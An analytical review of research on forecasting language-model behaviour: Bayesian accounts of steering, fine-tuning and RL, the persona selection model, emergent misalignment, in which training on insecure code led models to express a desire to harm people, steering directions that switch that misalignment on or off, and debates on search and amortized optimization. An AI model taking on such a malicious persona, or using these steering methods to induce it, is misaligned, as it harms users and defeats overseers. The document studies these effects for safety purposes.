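Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the change comes after 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds brings it forward to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 delays it to 64. A moderate change in steering can therefore greatly change how many examples a prompt can safely contain.

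Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five sets of yes-or-no questions, each about one personality, such as a narcissistic one or one that finds life meaningless. The prompt contained up to 128 answers in character. They fitted the four constants without the data from some steering strengths, then predicted the model's answers at those strengths. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at 0.98, and the predicted turning points did so at 0.97.

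These are real forecasts, but the researchers had already measured the same personality at other steering strengths, so they did not have to predict how a new personality would behave. The formula fits average behavior better than individual answers, and it covers only two alternatives at a time. It fails when the steering is too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini.

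The good fit also doesn't establish that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. Adding 2 to the log odds has the same effect on the answer whether we call it a change in the prior or extra evidence. The formula gives later examples less weight, which a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would not do. This discount makes the formula more accurate, but it comes from earlier measurements of learning curves, not from Bayes' rule.

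### One update rule for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Forecasting a model's behavior would be simpler if training after the initial stage followed the same rule as a prompt. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) argues that the objectives of in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and a common form of reinforcement learning do follow the same rule.

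In that form of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward r for each answer but pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. The best possible compromise has an exact formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the probability of the data. Suppose a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B's reward is one point higher. If β is 0.5, B's odds rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability becomes 45%. If β is 0.25, the factor is 55 and B's probability becomes 86%. An answer with zero probability under the old model still has zero probability afterward, as an excluded hypothesis does under Bayes' rule.

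The mathematics is sound, and Fan limits the claim to the targets of the methods and the general form of their updates. The equation describes how the probabilities of answers to one prompt should change when someone rewards those answers. It doesn't cover the hardest part of forecasting, which is how the model's answers to other prompts will change, because that depends on what the network's weights share between prompts. The developer also chooses the reward, so it isn't evidence about the world, and there is no reason to expect a larger reward to bring the model closer to the truth.

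Fan's experiments with small Qwen3 models illustrate that training methods with the same theoretical target can change a model in different ways. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, changed the weights in almost identical directions while the training answers came from a model close to the reference model, with a cosine similarity of about 1. But GRPO is a variant of PPO, so this agreement is weak evidence for the theory. Fine-tuning on reward-weighted answers, which has the same theoretical target, moved the weights in a different direction, with a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Fan measured these directions only in the last two layers, and none of the experiments tested ordinary few-shot prompting.

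In another experiment, on a set of mathematics problems, 99% of the groups of attempts had no variation in reward, so the update had nothing to reinforce. After Fan turned off the model's extended reasoning and doubled the length limit, the figure fell to 60%. Fan presents the lack of variation as a failure of support. But the share of answers that the grading program could read also rose, from under 1% to 85%, so the main problem was probably that the model did not finish its answers in a readable form. The lesson for forecasters is that a behavior can have a positive probability in theory and still be missing from every sample that training uses.

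### Personas as hypotheses

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call such broad changes after narrow training emergent misalignment. An equation that treats each prompt separately can't predict these changes, but a prior over characters might.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They state this idea formally in Bayesian terms. Pretraining supplies a prior distribution over personas, each later training example is evidence about the Assistant, and the result is a posterior distribution over what the Assistant is like.

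Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is careful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a careful persona inserts a security flaw without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. One example of an unrequested flaw reduces the odds to about 2 to 1, and a second makes them about 25 to 1 in favor of the malicious persona. If the user had asked for insecure code, both personas would supply it equally often, and the odds would not change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a matching experimental control, in which the broad misalignment largely disappears when the same code appears in training as material for a security course.

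Evidence also comes from inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a small set of directions in a model's activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models, and that adjusting single features could switch the misalignment on or off.

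These interventions are good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something the model already had, but weaker evidence that it does so by Bayes' rule. By the calculation above, thousands of examples of insecure code would make the malicious persona nearly certain. Yet in the original experiments, the models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and only 6% of the time on a larger set of 48. These low rates don't refute the account, since a malicious character might answer most questions normally, but they do show that the account can't be used to predict rates until someone specifies how often each persona would misbehave.

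The effect of a text also depends on its form. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents associated with the misaligned features did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and answers made from the same content did. This may be because a document is evidence about its author, while an answer to an instruction is evidence about the Assistant. That explanation would fit the account, but it was proposed after the result was known.

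A commenter on *the persona selection model* argued that the persona account would have worked just as well if models trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, since most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. Both a careless persona and a malicious one fit the training examples, so the forecast depends on the prior over personas, which nobody had measured before seeing the result.

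A reply defended the account by arguing that the flaws in the training code look deliberate, since the model adds them for no apparent reason. The commenter answered that ordinary programmers make many of the same mistakes every day. In another example, models trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter conceded that it would be a stretch to find a modern group whose members write like that.

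The same discussion includes a proposal for a proper forward test, in which researchers would train a model on documents about two invented assistants, John and Sam. Both like going to the beach, but John also likes football and Sam likes basketball. The researchers would then train the model to say that it likes the beach, and ask it about sports. Liking the beach is equally good evidence for both assistants, so a Bayesian forecast depends only on the prior. If the prior were proportional to the number of documents, nine times as many about John as about Sam would give odds of 9 to 1 in favor of football. Researchers could vary the ratio and write down the forecast before each run.

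Some ways of forecasting a model's behavior don't require listing every persona or knowing its prior weight. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic". How far fine-tuning shifted a model along a vector correlated strongly with how much the model then showed the trait. The researchers proposed measuring training data along these vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training, which would estimate the effect of the evidence directly.

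A more basic problem is that fine-tuning may change the personas themselves, whereas Bayesian updating moves weight between fixed hypotheses. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models play 100 different characters and answer a morality questionnaire as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so fine-tuning itself caused part of the change. Across four model families, repeated answers from the same character also became less consistent, and more so after training on insecure code than on secure code. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge.

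Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as changing how likely each character is. If so, a forecaster can't just take the original model's behaviors and update how likely each one is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account also does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be.

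Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is conditioning on evidence. In one of their experiments, a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it prefers if the coin lands heads, or a harmful task if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's text, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained version typically gave heads and tails about equal probability. Post-training had changed how the model predicted a coin flip, even though the coin is not part of the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behavior the persona accounts for.

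### Does amortization make a system safer?

Some arguments about AI safety depend on a distinction between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out the best response to each new situation when it arises, as a chess program does by searching through possible moves. An amortized optimizer relies on a function it learned in training.

The argument for safety is that a direct optimizer with enough computation can find plans unlike anything it has done before, whereas more computation only brings an amortized optimizer closer to the posterior that its training data imply. If that posterior gives little weight to dangerous behavior, a better approximation should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly. Developers would then have to examine the dataset as carefully as the goal they reward.

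Critics reply that a trained network may itself contain a search. Training selects for good answers, and for some problems the best way to produce them may be to run an optimization inside the forward pass. In experiments, transformers approximate gradient descent on regression problems, so a fixed network can run at least a simple iterative method. Defenders of the distinction answer that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for a deep search, and that goal-directed behavior alone doesn't prove that a network is searching. The chess network that played at grandmaster level without search supports the second point, since an observer who saw only its moves might well have thought it was looking ahead.

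But the limit on depth applies to a single forward pass, and a language model that reasons in writing makes many. It can propose a step, reread it, and revise it. Developers can also build an explicit search around a network and use the network to suggest options. Fan describes reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 as combining the two kinds of optimization, in which the model searches when it is asked a question and training then compresses the results into the weights. A forecast based only on the amortized part would miss what the search adds.

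The claim that amortized systems are predictable also needs better support. Scaling laws describe how loss on familiar data falls with more computation, but they don't cover behavior on unfamiliar data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar datasets a deployed model might be given. Even on familiar tasks, when networks made nearly the same forecasts at the training length, their forecasts diverged on longer sequences.

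### Learning that nobody planned

The forecasting procedure starts with a list of tasks or behaviors, which assumes that someone knows what the network has learned to adapt to. Ortega and colleagues warn that meta-learning can arise without anyone planning it. If a system with memory is trained to predict a stream in which hidden conditions change, it can lower its loss by inferring the current conditions. It may therefore learn to adapt even if its developers thought they were training it on a single task.

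A developer can't rule out adaptation after training just because the weights are fixed. This matters for safety because a system may behave one way at the start of a long interaction and another way after it has taken in some evidence. A simple check is to measure whether the system's performance or behavior changes over the course of an input. This can reveal adaptation, but only to the kinds of evidence the tester thinks to supply.

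Daniel C's post ends with a more hopeful argument. An advanced AI will often have to revise its ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. If people have specified a goal in terms of the old concepts, the goal could then no longer refer to anything. Daniel C suggests that efficient learning may require representing hypotheses in particular ways, such as dividing them into loosely coupled parts, and that some features of these representations may stay the same when the ontology changes. Developers could then attach human preferences to the stable features. If people use similar representations, the way their preferences persist when they change their minds might offer a model for doing this.

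The evidence from trained networks is mixed. The persona directions that survive from pretraining into fine-tuning are a modest example of stable structure, and researchers have found readable beliefs in several small transformers. But Gibson and colleagues found that networks with the same design and training tasks could develop different circuits from different starting weights, and recurrent networks and transformers reached similar losses through different internal stages. Learners can apparently predict well without sharing the same internal structure. None of these networks had to replace its concepts while keeping a goal, which is the case that matters for the proposal. A test would have to change the world that a network models, let it learn new concepts, and check whether a pointer to some object still picks out the same object.
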